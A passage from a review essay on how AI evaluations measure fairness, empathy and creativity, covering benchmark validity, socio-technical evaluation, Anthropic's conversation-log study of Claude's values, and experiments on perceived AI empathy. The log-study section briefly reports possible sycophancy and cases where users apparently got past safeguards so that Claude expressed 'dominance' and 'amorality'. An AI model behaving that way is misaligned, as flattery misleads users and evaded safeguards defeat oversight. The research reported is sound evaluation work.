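| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Disabled readers point out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational". |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with sound measures of the same thing? | A classifier trained on the same patterns finds far fewer cases than the annotators did. |
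| Discriminant | Do the scores differ from measures of other things? | The score goes up for any hostile text, including a rant about parking. |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict related facts that the measure doesn't use? | High-scoring outputs should more often follow prompts that mention one of the groups. |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores fit what researchers already know? | Demeaning text is a common cause of complaints, so high-scoring outputs should draw more of them. |
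| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | A filter built on the scores blocks replies to disabled users who want help writing about their own lives. |

The boundaries between some of the seven types of validity are blurred, and some traditions merge predictive and hypothesis validity. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and a score that is valid enough for one purpose may not be for another.

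Face validity is the weakest evidence because plausible scores can still be wrong, but a score that looks implausible is unlikely to pass the other checks. Consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using a measure, is the least familiar to engineers. Using a measure can change the thing it measures. For example, rating teachers by test results encourages them to teach to the test.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested convergent and discriminant validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing how the benchmarks ranked the models. They excluded eight benchmarks for technical reasons, such as scores too close together to distinguish the models. A convergent check normally needs an already validated measure, and AI has few, if any, so they compared whole groups of benchmarks with the same stated subject.

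Rankings from different reasoning tests mostly agreed. Rankings from different bias tests often didn't, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero, so a model that ranked well on one was no more likely, and sometimes less likely, to rank well on the other. Tests of gender bias from different benchmarks also agreed less with each other than the gender and race versions of a single benchmark did. The rankings therefore seem to have depended more on a test's design than on the type of bias it was meant to measure.

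BBQ, a popular bias test, is the most awkward case because it may also measure reasoning. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced or may just be reasoning badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported with recent commercial releases.

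Another test, DecodingTrust-Fair, has models guess whether a person earns more than $50,000 from attributes such as race, gender, age and education, and penalizes differences between groups. Models that did better on tests of knowledge tended to do worse on this one. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model that knows more about real inequality may produce larger gaps and so score worse. The aiXamine fairness score includes tests of both these general types in its average.

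The scoring method also had a large effect. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, those that used a model judge tended to rank models similarly, even when they tested different subjects. Desai and colleagues did not test whether this carries over to empathy. If it does, a high empathy score from a model judge may partly reflect a general ability to produce answers that model judges rate highly.

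These results don't prove that the bias tests are bad, for two reasons. First, bias may be several different things, and good tests of different things need not agree. The Apgar score for newborn babies, for example, combines five signs that don't have to rise and fall together. Second, Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which raises scores on many tests at once and may explain some of BBQ's link with reasoning. But a score that rises as a model gets cleverer, whatever the reason, is a poor guide for a buyer who wants to know whether the model is prejudiced.

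### When people disagree about the meaning

Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as essentially contested, which means that it has several meanings that depend on context and sometimes conflict. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) gives a plainer example, hate speech. One definition covers speech that promotes violence, and another covers speech that denies the basic standing of vulnerable groups. A post saying that members of some religion can never be real citizens meets the second definition but contains no call to violence. Two careful teams using different definitions could report very different amounts of hate speech on the same website.

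Group fairness requires a system to treat groups similarly, and individual fairness requires it to treat similar people similarly. A bank that approves 60% of men and 60% of women satisfies one version of group fairness but may still reject a woman whose finances match those of a man it has accepted. We can't calculate how much her case should matter. Jacobs and Wallach think that researchers who argue over the two definitions are really arguing about values, and they interpret the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, in the same way.

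They want such arguments held openly because the people most affected can't easily join in once the disagreement is expressed in mathematics. A loan applicant may have a view on whether equal approval rates matter more than equal treatment of similar people, but is less likely to have one on a constraint in a training procedure.

Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, adds that these measurement choices act as policy even when nobody adopted them as policy. A company that measures employee quality by past salary will carry existing gender and racial pay gaps into its promotions. HumaniBench's rule that lowers a model's accuracy score for declining to guess an athlete's ethnicity is a small example. Jacobs also warns that calling a system "fair" on a narrow definition can make unequal results look acceptable.

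Even when people debate a definition openly, they still have to choose one, and every definition leaves something out. Wallach and colleagues admit that picking certain groups for their example gives the others lower priority.

### How to justify a metric

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) argue in *Measuring the right thing* that reporting every available fairness metric and letting readers decide only postpones the choice of metric, because an assessor with conflicting figures must still judge whether the system is acceptable.

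They propose two steps for AI impact assessments, which are reviews of a system's likely effects. The assessor first moves from the concept to a conception, a specific reading of it that suits the setting and serves the purpose people have the concept for. They suggest that the purpose of fairness is to promote social harmony and trust. The assessor then derives the metric from that conception.

Their main example is a bank that uses software to approve loans. They take their conception of fairness from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they most benefit the worst-off and exist under fair equality of opportunity. The assessor therefore looks for the kind of error that most harms the worst-off applicants. Simulations by Liu and colleagues suggest that this is a loan the borrower can't repay. In many of their runs, forcing approval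 rates to be equal across groups led the bank to make more such loans to the disadvantaged group, which left its members worse off. So the assessor should compare how often each group receives loans that its members can't repay, and give less weight to approval rates. In medical diagnosis, a missed illness may do the most harm, and the assessor would then need a different metric for the same conception of fairness.

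Car insurance shows how much a fairness score depends on the definition of fairness. Suppose one group of drivers costs an insurer $900 each per year and an equally large group costs $300 each. If fairness means sharing all risks equally, everyone should pay $600. If it means that people who face similar risks should share the cost of bad luck, drivers in the first group should pay $900 and those in the second $300, and a flat premium would overcharge the safer drivers by $300 each. A metric based on either definition is easy to calculate and correct for that definition.

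The second step is more convincing than the first. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp concede that Buijsman's earlier argument for the loan metric appealed to the influence of Rawls's theory rather than defending it. They also expect that choosing between conceptions will remain difficult in practice, so they ask assessors to at least state which one they chose and why. This is a modest result, but it would let a critic of the bank challenge the actual reason for its metric.

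A single metric will rarely be enough to measure a value. An employer that filled jobs by lottery would give every group the same chance, but most applicants would still call it unfair because they also expect the employer to consider merit.

### Is it worth the trouble?

Wallach and colleagues answer several objections they have heard in conversation, including that current tests are flawed but more or less work, and that everyone uses them. They reply that such tests aren't good enough now that people use AI systems in so many real settings. This establishes a need for better tests, but it doesn't show that defining a value before scoring it produces them. Neither Wallach and colleagues nor Corvi and colleagues report scores for a real system using the demeaning-text definition, so they have yet to show that it catches harms a quicker test would miss.

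Others say that they already think about their assumptions or check their scores against labelled data. Wallach and colleagues answer that writing the assumptions down should then be easy, and may reveal some that nobody had noticed. They add that checking against labelled data tests only one narrow kind of validity, and that the labels may have the same faults as the scores.

The more serious objection is that this work takes time, effort and money. Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that checking reliability and validity can be time-consuming. Wallach and colleagues say that people without the time or money to consult social scientists can use the four levels on their own, though for high-stakes uses it is "probably a good idea" to consult them, mainly when writing the definition and checking validity. They also agree that changing the field's habits would be a lot of work.

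Some of the practitioners Harvey and colleagues interviewed didn't even have time to search for existing tests, several saw little reward for measuring this kind of harm, and some gave low priority to any harm they had no clear way to fix. The practitioners also seldom considered reliability, possibly because most tests had already failed on other grounds.

Some of this work is getting easier. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 GPU hours for their comparison, but they published the results, so the maker of a new test can run it on some of the same models and see which existing tests it resembles. Language models can also draft definitions. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), written for economists, notes that a model can produce many plausible scoring guides for a concept, each with slightly different boundaries, but "cannot tell the researcher which operationalization answers the research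 question". Researchers still have to choose among the guides, which is the slow part.

The debate over definitions may also never end. Jacobs and Wallach require only that researchers state which meaning a measure uses. This is reasonable, but if a bank, a hospital and a school each define fairness for themselves, nobody can compare their scores, and comparison was the main argument for standard tests. Wallach and colleagues would standardize the process instead, so that readers can at least see when two scores are comparable. Harvey and colleagues suggest tests built from parts that users can adapt, but accept that a test tailored to one setting usually transfers less well to others.

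Defining a concept carefully sometimes leads researchers to conclude that they can't measure it by scoring a system's text. Earlier lists of harms from language systems included a reduced ability to take part in public debate. Corvi and colleagues point out that this happens to people and is not a feature of any sentence. Counting passages in a chatbot's outputs can't measure it, so they suggest studying how people behave over time under different conditions.

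## The case for measuring values where the system is used

Researchers who take the socio-technical view think evaluators are mistaken to look for fairness in a model's outputs. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that fairness and justice belong to social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, not to the tools people use within them. They call it a "category error" to describe a tool as fair without saying who will use it and for what.

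The main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court hearing and advises judges on whether to release the defendant before trial. Its developer may guarantee that, with certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, the racial disparity in treatment will stay below a stated figure. But judges don't have to follow the software's recommendations. Some ignore them and others depart from them in biased ways, so the guarantee may not hold for actual defendants.

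Suppose the software recommends detaining 30% of defendants in each of two groups. The judge detains all of them, and also detains 10% of the remaining defendants in group A and 20% in group B. The court then detains 37% of group A (30% plus a tenth of 70%) and 44% of group B, a gap created by the judge's decisions. A different judge might narrow a gap that the software had created. In both cases, an evaluator has to include the judge's decisions to measure how fairly the court treats people.

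Selbst and colleagues also warn against carrying a fairness method from one setting to another. Programmers prize code that works anywhere, and the same technique can predict loan defaults, reoffending or poor performance at work. But fairness requires different things in each of these settings, and its requirements may differ even between two courts.

This argument concerns fairness, but it extends to empathy. A kind reply may encourage a grieving person to phone a relative, or to keep talking to the chatbot instead. An evaluator can't tell from the text of the reply which effect it had.

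### From the model to its effects

*Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) starts from the gap between what a technology can do and what people need from it. Liao and Xiao expect this gap never to close completely, because people's needs are flexible and vary with the situation in ways that software cannot match. Every test is therefore a proxy for those needs, and should be judged by how closely it approximates them.

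Their example is a model that summarises someone's earlier emails and chats to help them write the next message. The user needs a summary that covers the important points, is easy to understand and helps them decide what to write. A standard benchmark might instead compare the model's summary of a news article with a sentence by a journalist. This test is unrealistic because the material is different and a close match with the journalist's sentence is weak evidence that the summary would help anyone. Human raters can judge more qualities, such as fluency and coherence, but they can't judge whether a summary is useful unless they are told what it is for.

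*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, offers a way to organise the missing tests. It divides evaluation into three layers, each including more of the setting than the last. The paper uses misinformation as its example. For fairness and empathy, we can use the layers to ask questions like these.

| Layer | What evaluators study | Fairness | Empathy |
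|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model and its technical parts | Are its answers worse in some languages? | Does the reply acknowledge the writer's grief? |
| Human interaction | People using the system | Do nurses follow its advice equally often for all patients? | Does the writer feel understood, and what do they do next? |
| Systemic impact | Institutions, the economy and society | Which groups end up with better care? | Do people turn to friends and counsellors less often? |

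Evaluators can work on all three layers at once. Capability tests remain necessary, because a model that misunderstands Tamil will serve Tamil speakers badly in any clinic. But Weidinger and colleagues argue, borrowing from safety engineering, that checking each part of a complex system separately doesn't establish that the whole is safe. Some effects also appear only at the widest layer. For example, if millions of people take ideas from the same model, each idea may look original while the collection becomes more uniform.

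*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides a system's effects into three orders. First-order effects are the system's immediate outputs, second-order effects are the longer-term consequences of using it, and third-order effects are broader changes in society. Benchmarks measure only the first. In an interview, *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), Reva Schwartz gives the example of a system that invents facts. The harm is much greater if users copy an invented fact than if they notice that it looks wrong and check it. Two systems with the same error rate could therefore have very different effects, and someone would have to watch the users to find out.

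### Two reviews of what researchers measure

Two reviews support the complaint that most evaluation covers only the model. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers and sorted them by 11 common principles of AI ethics and by the part of the system each one assesses. It is a different paper from Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks, which has a similar title.

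Fairness accounted for 46.4% of the measures, transparency for 21.1%, privacy for 14.2% and trust for 10.6%. The other seven principles, which include dignity, autonomy and solidarity, together accounted for about a tenth. Neither empathy nor creativity is among the principles. Of all the measures, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% its output, 25.4% the interaction with users and 16.2% the data, with some assessing more than one of these. Among fairness measures, 87.5% assessed the model or its output. The few measures of a full system mostly concerned energy use and emissions.

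More seriously, Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. Only 26.9% of the measures had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Only a few papers, all on environmental harm, tracked a measure over time.

Their main search ended in August 2023 and covered systems built for particular applications, so it largely missed general-purpose chatbots. They also counted the measures researchers had proposed, which may differ from those companies use.

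The second, more recent review concerns AI agents. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, examined 84 papers from January 2023 to April 2025. Of these, 83% used technical measures, such as task success and speed, and 30% used human-centred measures, such as trust and ease of use. Only 15% used both, and only 5% tracked anything over time.

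The 30% may be too high, since Jafari Meimandi and colleagues counted a paper as human-centred even when a language model had only simulated the users' ratings. The 15% matters because only studies with both kinds of measure can show whether better technical scores go with a better experience for users. The reviewers had no access to companies' private tests, which could differ from the published ones.

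### Methods for studying a system in use

The cheapest method is a scorecard that reports several measures on data resembling actual use. HELM partly does this by labelling each test with its task, subject and language. Liao and Xiao welcome the labels but object that HELM chose tasks that researchers already study, and applied the same measures whether or not users would care about them. A hospital could instead test several models on its own past cases and score them on what its staff need. The results would be repeatable and would let the hospital compare the models, but they wouldn't show whether doctors act on a model's output. Simulated users, like those in ImpactBench, can extend a scorecard to whole conversations if they behave enough like real users.

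In a controlled user study, researchers might assign people at random to work with or without the system, so that they can attribute a difference in results to it. They can record how often participants accept its suggestions, or how much it changes their threshold for acting. They can also compare groups of users and ask participants what they thought, but people may find a system useful when it isn't. Experiments also usually simplify the task, and a participant who is pretending to be upset may respond to a comforting message quite differently from someone who is really upset.

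Field tests move closer to ordinary use. Liao and Xiao use the term for studies of people doing their real tasks, which can reveal needs that nobody thought to include in a laboratory study. Schwartz and colleagues describe a more controlled design, in which hundreds or thousands of people would use a system over several sessions in a protected test environment, with random assignment where possible. Researchers would then label the conversations for whatever they are studying and ask participants what they did afterwards. Because the users vary, a developer would find it difficult to train a model on the questions in advance.

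This design can show what happens in regular use before a product is released, but a test environment still differs from a clinic or a classroom. Schwartz and colleagues also concede that results from thousands of people don't automatically support conclusions about democracy or the workforce. *Reality Check* is a proposal and reports no field results of its own.

Some effects take longer to appear than a single test lasts. Weidinger and colleagues mention the hypothesis that technology makes people feel more isolated, but only after frequent use and in the time between uses. Long-term follow-up, which measures the same people repeatedly, is the only one of these methods that can show individuals becoming dependent or losing skills. It is also the hardest to interpret. Over a year, users may change jobs or make friends, and the developer may replace the model. Without a comparison group,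 researchers can't tell which of these caused a change.

Evaluators can also ask the people a system affects to help decide what to measure. Schwartz and colleagues describe a process from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, that begins by identifying the groups most likely to suffer harm. The developer then involves them to a degree that matches the risk, from keeping them informed to giving them power over decisions. Participants can point out harms and uses the developer hasn't thought of, often before there is anything to test. But they can't establish how common a problem is, and the few who have time for meetings may not represent the rest.

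### What values does Claude express in real conversations?

A company whose system is already in use can also draw evidence from its conversation logs, where the users are real and nobody has set them a task. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, uses such logs to identify the values that the company's assistant, Claude, expresses.

The researchers began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model removed those that mainly called for facts, which left 308,210. Claude then read each remaining conversation and named the values shown in Claude's responses. They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or right that appears to influence a response. For example, if a user complains about a badly matched job and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the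 label might be "personal agency". To protect users' privacy, the model recorded only those user values that were stated openly.

The analysis identified 3,307 different values for Claude and 2,483 for users. The most common for Claude were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Human reviewers judged that the labels accurately described the conversations 98.8% of the time.

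Most of the other values were rare and depended on the subject. The researchers compared how often each value appeared in each kind of task with how often it would appear if values and tasks were unrelated. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in conversations about the ethics of technology. A test with a fixed list of values could easily have missed these.

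The researchers also had Claude classify how it had responded to the values users expressed. The published shares add up to 64.3%, so they are shares of the whole sample, including conversations in which the user expressed no values. The last column recalculates them as shares of only the conversations in which the user expressed values.

| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of all conversations | Share where the user expressed values |
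|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 43.9% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 22.6% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 4.7% |

Claude strongly resisted users mostly when they wanted harmful or unethical content. In conversations about mental health and relationships, it typically reframed the user's concern, acknowledging it but suggesting another way of looking at it, and often expressed "emotional validation". In 20.1% of supportive exchanges, Claude expressed the same value as the user. Huang and colleagues say they can't tell whether this is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

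The method also helped detect cases where users might have found ways around Claude's safeguards. In a few conversations, Claude expressed values such as "dominance" and "amorality", which Anthropic does not want it to express. The researchers passed these cases to the company's safety teams.

The main weakness is that Claude was used to evaluate its own replies. Its training emphasises helpfulness, which may make it more likely to apply that label, the most common one in the results. The results also depend on how the researchers worded the question. Claude found user values in 45.1% of conversations when asked to list those stated openly, but in 64.3% when asked to classify its own response to them. The high agreement with human reviewers is reassuring about individual labels, but a reviewer who accepts "helpfulness" as a fair description might also have accepted a different label.

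The study covers one week, one company and models that Anthropic has since replaced. It records the values in what Claude wrote, but not their effects on readers. A log can show that Claude offered emotional validation to someone with a troubled marriage, but not what happened after that person closed the window. The study therefore covers the first of the three layers and only part of the second.

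### Cost, privacy, comparability and late results

Cost is the most obvious objection to studying systems in use. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that surveys and long observation cost more and take longer than working with existing data. Liao and Xiao accept cheap tests for an early prototype or a first academic paper on a new algorithm, but think it irresponsible for an organisation to rely on them alone when it releases a system widely. They add that expensive studies can improve cheap ones. For example, a field study might find that good summaries lead to better conversations between colleagues, and evaluators could then look for a rating or an automatic score that tracks this improvement.

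Jafari Meimandi and colleagues say that finding problems with trust early often speeds up a launch because it saves rework. This is plausible, but they give no figures. Schwartz and colleagues propose sharing the cost of testing through hubs run with universities, companies and civil society, though these hubs would first have to be built.

Privacy is harder to deal with, because the most informative data are often the most personal. Weidinger and colleagues warn that collecting the data needed to compare groups can put communities at risk. Some people may also see being included in an evaluation as surveillance. To protect privacy, Huang and colleagues had only language models read the conversations. The models left out private details, and the researchers discarded any feature found in only one or a few conversations. These precautions make the study more acceptable but less informative,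 since rare cases disappear and outsiders can't check the labels against the conversations. However, Anthropic published the list of values and their frequencies.

Measuring values where a system is used makes results harder to compare, since a result from one court may be a poor guide to another. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose a small common core of measures with additions for each sector, much as safety rules for aircraft and medicines differ in detail but share a structure. They also recommend standard questionnaires for qualities such as trust and workload. Only 18% of the human-centred measures in their review used a validated instrument, so even two studies of trust in the same product may be hard to compare. A common core would make comparison easier, but it would bring back some of the abstraction that Selbst and colleagues object to.

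The last objection is that the best evidence arrives after release, when the system may already have done harm. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be used on an unreleased model and call it a complement to earlier tests. Weidinger and colleagues describe the problem as Collingridge's dilemma, after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology. As a technology develops, evaluators learn more about its effects but become less able to change it.

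They propose evaluating repeatedly, starting with the training data or a small early version of the model, and monitoring the system's effects after release. Developers can also update software once it is in use, which makes the dilemma less severe than it is for a bridge or a power station. An update can correct future recommendations to judges, but it can't undo the months that defendants have already spent in jail.

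## The case that some values do not lie in the output

A field study can record whether grieving people slept better or phoned a relative after talking to a chatbot. Some researchers think that even a complete record of this kind would leave out part of what people want from empathy. Suppose a friend and a chatbot send the same message of condolence. On this view, the friend has given something more, because the friend cared and took the trouble to write. Similar arguments apply to creativity, which may depend on how someone arrived at an idea, and to fair treatment, which may depend on how someone reached a decision. If these arguments are right, better definitions and better graders won't capture the difference, because the two messages are identical and any method that scores only the text must give them the same score.

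### What "empathy" covers

The argument works better for some parts of empathy than for others. *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, from the Association for Psychological Science, summarises a recent paper by the psychologist Mark Davis and colleagues, who think the word "empathy" has become so broad that it may lose its scientific usefulness. Researchers commit what they call the jingle fallacy when they assume that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy when they give different names to essentially the same thing. Davis and colleagues would keep "empathy" as an umbrella term and use narrower terms for research claims, including these three.

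| Component | What it means | For someone whose father has just died |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective taking | Forming a picture of what another person thinks or feels | Realising that they dread telling the children |
| Vicarious affect | Having a similar emotion in response to theirs | Feeling sad on reading their message |
| Sympathy or compassion | Concern for their well-being and a wish to relieve their suffering | Wanting to make the week easier for them |

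Experiments on AI usually call roughly the same three things cognitive, affective (or emotional) and motivational empathy.

A reply can be good evidence of perspective taking, because an author who identifies the right worry has in some sense understood it. The other two components of empathy concern what happens inside the author. "My heart aches for you" reads the same whether or not its author feels anything. A single empathy score, like the one HumaniBench gives for emotion, tone and perspective together, therefore combines a component that an author can demonstrate in text with others that an author can only claim to have.

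### Thin and thick empathy

According to one explanation, the chatbot's message lacks personal investment. Human empathy takes time, attention and emotional energy, which a friend chooses to give by sitting through a difficult conversation, whereas a chatbot gives up nothing. According to the Association for Psychological Science, this difference has led researchers such as Molly Crockett of Princeton University to distinguish "thin" from "thick" empathy. Roughly, thin empathy is the supportive message alone, and thick empathy includes the investment behind it. The printed verse in a condolence card is thin, since a stranger wrote it for anybody. The friend who chooses and posts the card adds the investment, but a score based only on the verse would be the same without it.

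Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, puts more weight on the relationship. He told the association that empathy between people builds a bond that either person can rely on later. A chatbot will also be available later, more dependably than most friends, but the user can't do anything for it in return, and its availability at 2 a.m. doesn't show that it values that user in particular.

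*Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (Thornton, 2026) uses the "wisdom of the crowd" to explain why a language model's replies sound so good if nobody is caring. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses at the weight of an animal at a livestock fair. The guesses varied widely, but their average was very close to the true weight because the individual errors cancelled out. A language model has learned from the writing of countless people consoling one another, and Thornton thinks its replies similarly lose the clumsiness of any one person's attempt. On this view, users get "a synthesis of human empathy" rather than empathy from the machine.

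There is some support for this in the replies themselves. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, compared 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 written by people, looking for ten tactics such as paraphrasing and validating someone's feelings. The models' replies closely followed a template that people like. Averaging is probably not the whole explanation, because condolences, unlike guesses at a weight, have no right answer to cluster around. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of replies, which rewards popular wording over typical wording.

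We also can't tell from the source of the words whether they are worth less to the person who reads them. Thornton treats that as a separate question and compares AI empathy to a placebo. He argues that even if AI empathy clearly makes people feel better, that may not be enough to justify using it.

### The same words with a different author

If part of empathy lies outside the text, people should value a reply differently when only its author changes. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies that tested this with 6,282 participants.

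In the first study, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. GPT-4 wrote every reply, but the researchers told some people that an AI was writing it and others that another participant was. People who believed that a person had written to them rated the reply as more empathic. The difference between the two groups' average ratings was 0.34 times the typical spread of the ratings (Cohen's d = 0.34). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating from the "human" group would be higher than one from the "AI" group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

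This effect is modest but seems real. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study at Stanford with 272 people and a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found an effect size of d = 0.47.

In a later study, Rubin and colleagues had the AI emphasise one component of empathy at a time. Replies that stressed understanding got almost the same ratings whether they were labelled as human or AI, according to *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, where one of the researchers, Amit Goldenberg, works. Replies that stressed shared feeling or care were rated higher when people thought a human had written them. The researchers also let participants choose between an immediate AI reply and a wait for a human one. Many chose to wait. Some chose to wait just so that a person would read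 what they had written, even though they would get no reply. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the value lies entirely in the text, because these participants chose an option that produced no text to score.

But an answer's wording also matters, often more than its stated author. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, varied both. They used 65 patient questions from a medical forum on Reddit, each with one answer from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 people read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer's empathy from 1 to 5. The stated author was not always the real one.

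| Who wrote the answer | Readers told "physician" | Readers told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Changing the label moved the average rating by about 0.3 points, and changing the text moved it by about 1. Readers therefore still rated the chatbot's answers above the physicians' when both were correctly labeled. Coders who didn't know who had written each answer found the physicians' answers far more rushed, which is understandable on a public forum and may not reflect how doctors write to their own patients. The label effect is less certain than the text effect. After the researchers removed people who were inattentive or had forgotten the stated author, 978 remained in the "physician" groups and only 476 in the "chatbot" groups, so the two may no longer have been comparable.

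*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that consistently finds two opposing effects. People rate AI-written language as more empathic, but they rate language as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it. They also tend to prefer human empathy even when they have rated the AI's higher.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) shows this preference. Participants imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", and the labels were always true. Across three studies with 543 people, they chose the human deck in 57% to 62% of rounds, but they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic. The gap was 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first study. It shrank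 to 0.18 in the third, which used human replies selected for quality, some of them written by trained crisis responders. So part of the AI's advantage in such studies comes from comparing it with ordinary people who aren't especially good at writing empathetic replies.

Not every experiment finds a penalty for the AI label. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked 641 people to rate advice for someone facing a break-up. GPT-4 had written half of the texts and people had written the other half, and each participant saw them labelled as human, as AI or not at all. GPT-4's advice scored higher for understanding (d = 0.50) and for motivation to help (d = 0.34), whatever the label. Average ratings were slightly lower under the AI label on every measure, but the differences did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.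 A second experiment with 500 people also gave limited evidence of a penalty.

One possible reason is that these participants were judging advice meant for someone else. People who have just described their own troubles have more reason to care who is listening. The questions may also have been too imprecise. Participants who were told that an AI wrote the advice still gave an average rating above 3 out of 5 when asked whether the author seemed to have had similar emotions or experiences. Few of them can have believed that a language model had been through a break-up, so they were probably rating how the text sounded.

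### A missing component or a prejudice?

Readers give a response lower ratings when it is labelled as AI-generated. Sceptics can say this is because readers realise that something is missing, but readers may simply be biased against machines, as an employer might mark down a good application after seeing the applicant's name.

The results for the separate components favour the sceptics. A general prejudice against AI should lower ratings for understanding as well as for care, but in the studies by Rubin and colleagues, mostly the ratings for shared feeling and care fell. Zhao found the same pattern, with a smaller and statistically insignificant gap for understanding.

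Studies of medical advice suggest the opposite. Readers in the study by Ruben and colleagues also rated "chatbot" answers lower on quality, liking and trust, and trust fell slightly more than empathy did. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* compared three author labels in a first study of 1,050 people. The AI label reduced ratings of empathy (d = 0.27) and reliability (d = 0.28) about equally. Advice attributed to a human working with AI was rated no higher than advice attributed to AI alone, although the first label implied that a person capable of caring had taken part. Ong and colleagues suggest that people generally mistrust algorithms, according to an APS Observer *Teaching* column on their review.

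Mistrust isn't always prejudice, however. Patients usually can't check medical advice for themselves, and a physician who gives bad advice can lose a licence. The label made no difference to how comprehensible readers found the advice, which they could judge from the page. They seem to have lowered their ratings mainly for qualities to which the author's identity is relevant. Both explanations are probably partly right, with distrust accounting for more of the lower ratings in medical advice and the missing component accounting for more in emotional support.

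Effort is a harder case for the sceptics. Wenger and colleagues found that participants thought the AI's replies took more effort than the human ones. If people value empathy for the effort behind it, they should see little effort in a reply that they know a machine produced in seconds. Participants also rated replies as more empathic when they seemed to take more effort, and this link was stronger for human replies than for the AI's. People do seem to care about effort, but they apparently judge it from the wording, and a model can imitate effort in its wording without making any.

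A cleaner test would leave out machines. Researchers could tell one group that a person had written a reply specially for them, and tell another that the person had pasted in a stock message. If the second group gave lower ratings, prejudice against AI could not be the cause. The nearest existing evidence comes from the studies by Rubin and colleagues, in which participants gave lower ratings to "human" replies when they suspected that an AI had helped. Zhao's smaller replication did not find a statistically significant effect of this kind, and prejudice against AI could also explain the lower ratings.

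Experiments of this type cannot settle whether the sceptics are right, because ratings record only what people perceive. Someone who wrongly believes that a chatbot loves them may give it full marks, but a sceptic would say that they still lack the love they wanted. The experiments can show that people care who wrote to them, but not whether they are right to care, which is an ethical question.

### How an idea or a decision came about

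The corresponding dispute about creativity is whether it lies in the process or the product. If two students hand in the same elegant proof, but one worked it out and the other remembered it from a book, an examiner who sees only the page must give them equal marks. A teacher who wants to know which student is creative needs to know how each arrived at the proof. On the process view, creativity includes exploring possibilities, noticing which are promising and having some reason to pursue them, while on the product view a new and useful result is enough.

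Which view is appropriate depends on why someone is asking. A manufacturer that needs a better hinge can reasonably ignore how the designer thought of it. But if a school sets creative writing so that pupils learn to develop ideas, a fine story from a chatbot doesn't serve that purpose. Creativity tests mostly score products, so even if they worked perfectly, they wouldn't show the school how a pupil arrived at a story.

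The equivalent idea for fairness is procedural fairness, which concerns how someone reaches a decision rather than the decision itself. Suppose two people are correctly refused a disability benefit. An official interviews one of them, explains the refusal and tells her how to appeal. The other gets a one-line rejection. A fairness metric that compares approval or error rates between groups records the same outcome for both, but only the second applicant can complain that he had no chance to put his case and can't challenge reasons nobody gave him. His complaint has something in common with the wish of those participants who waited just so that a person would read their story.

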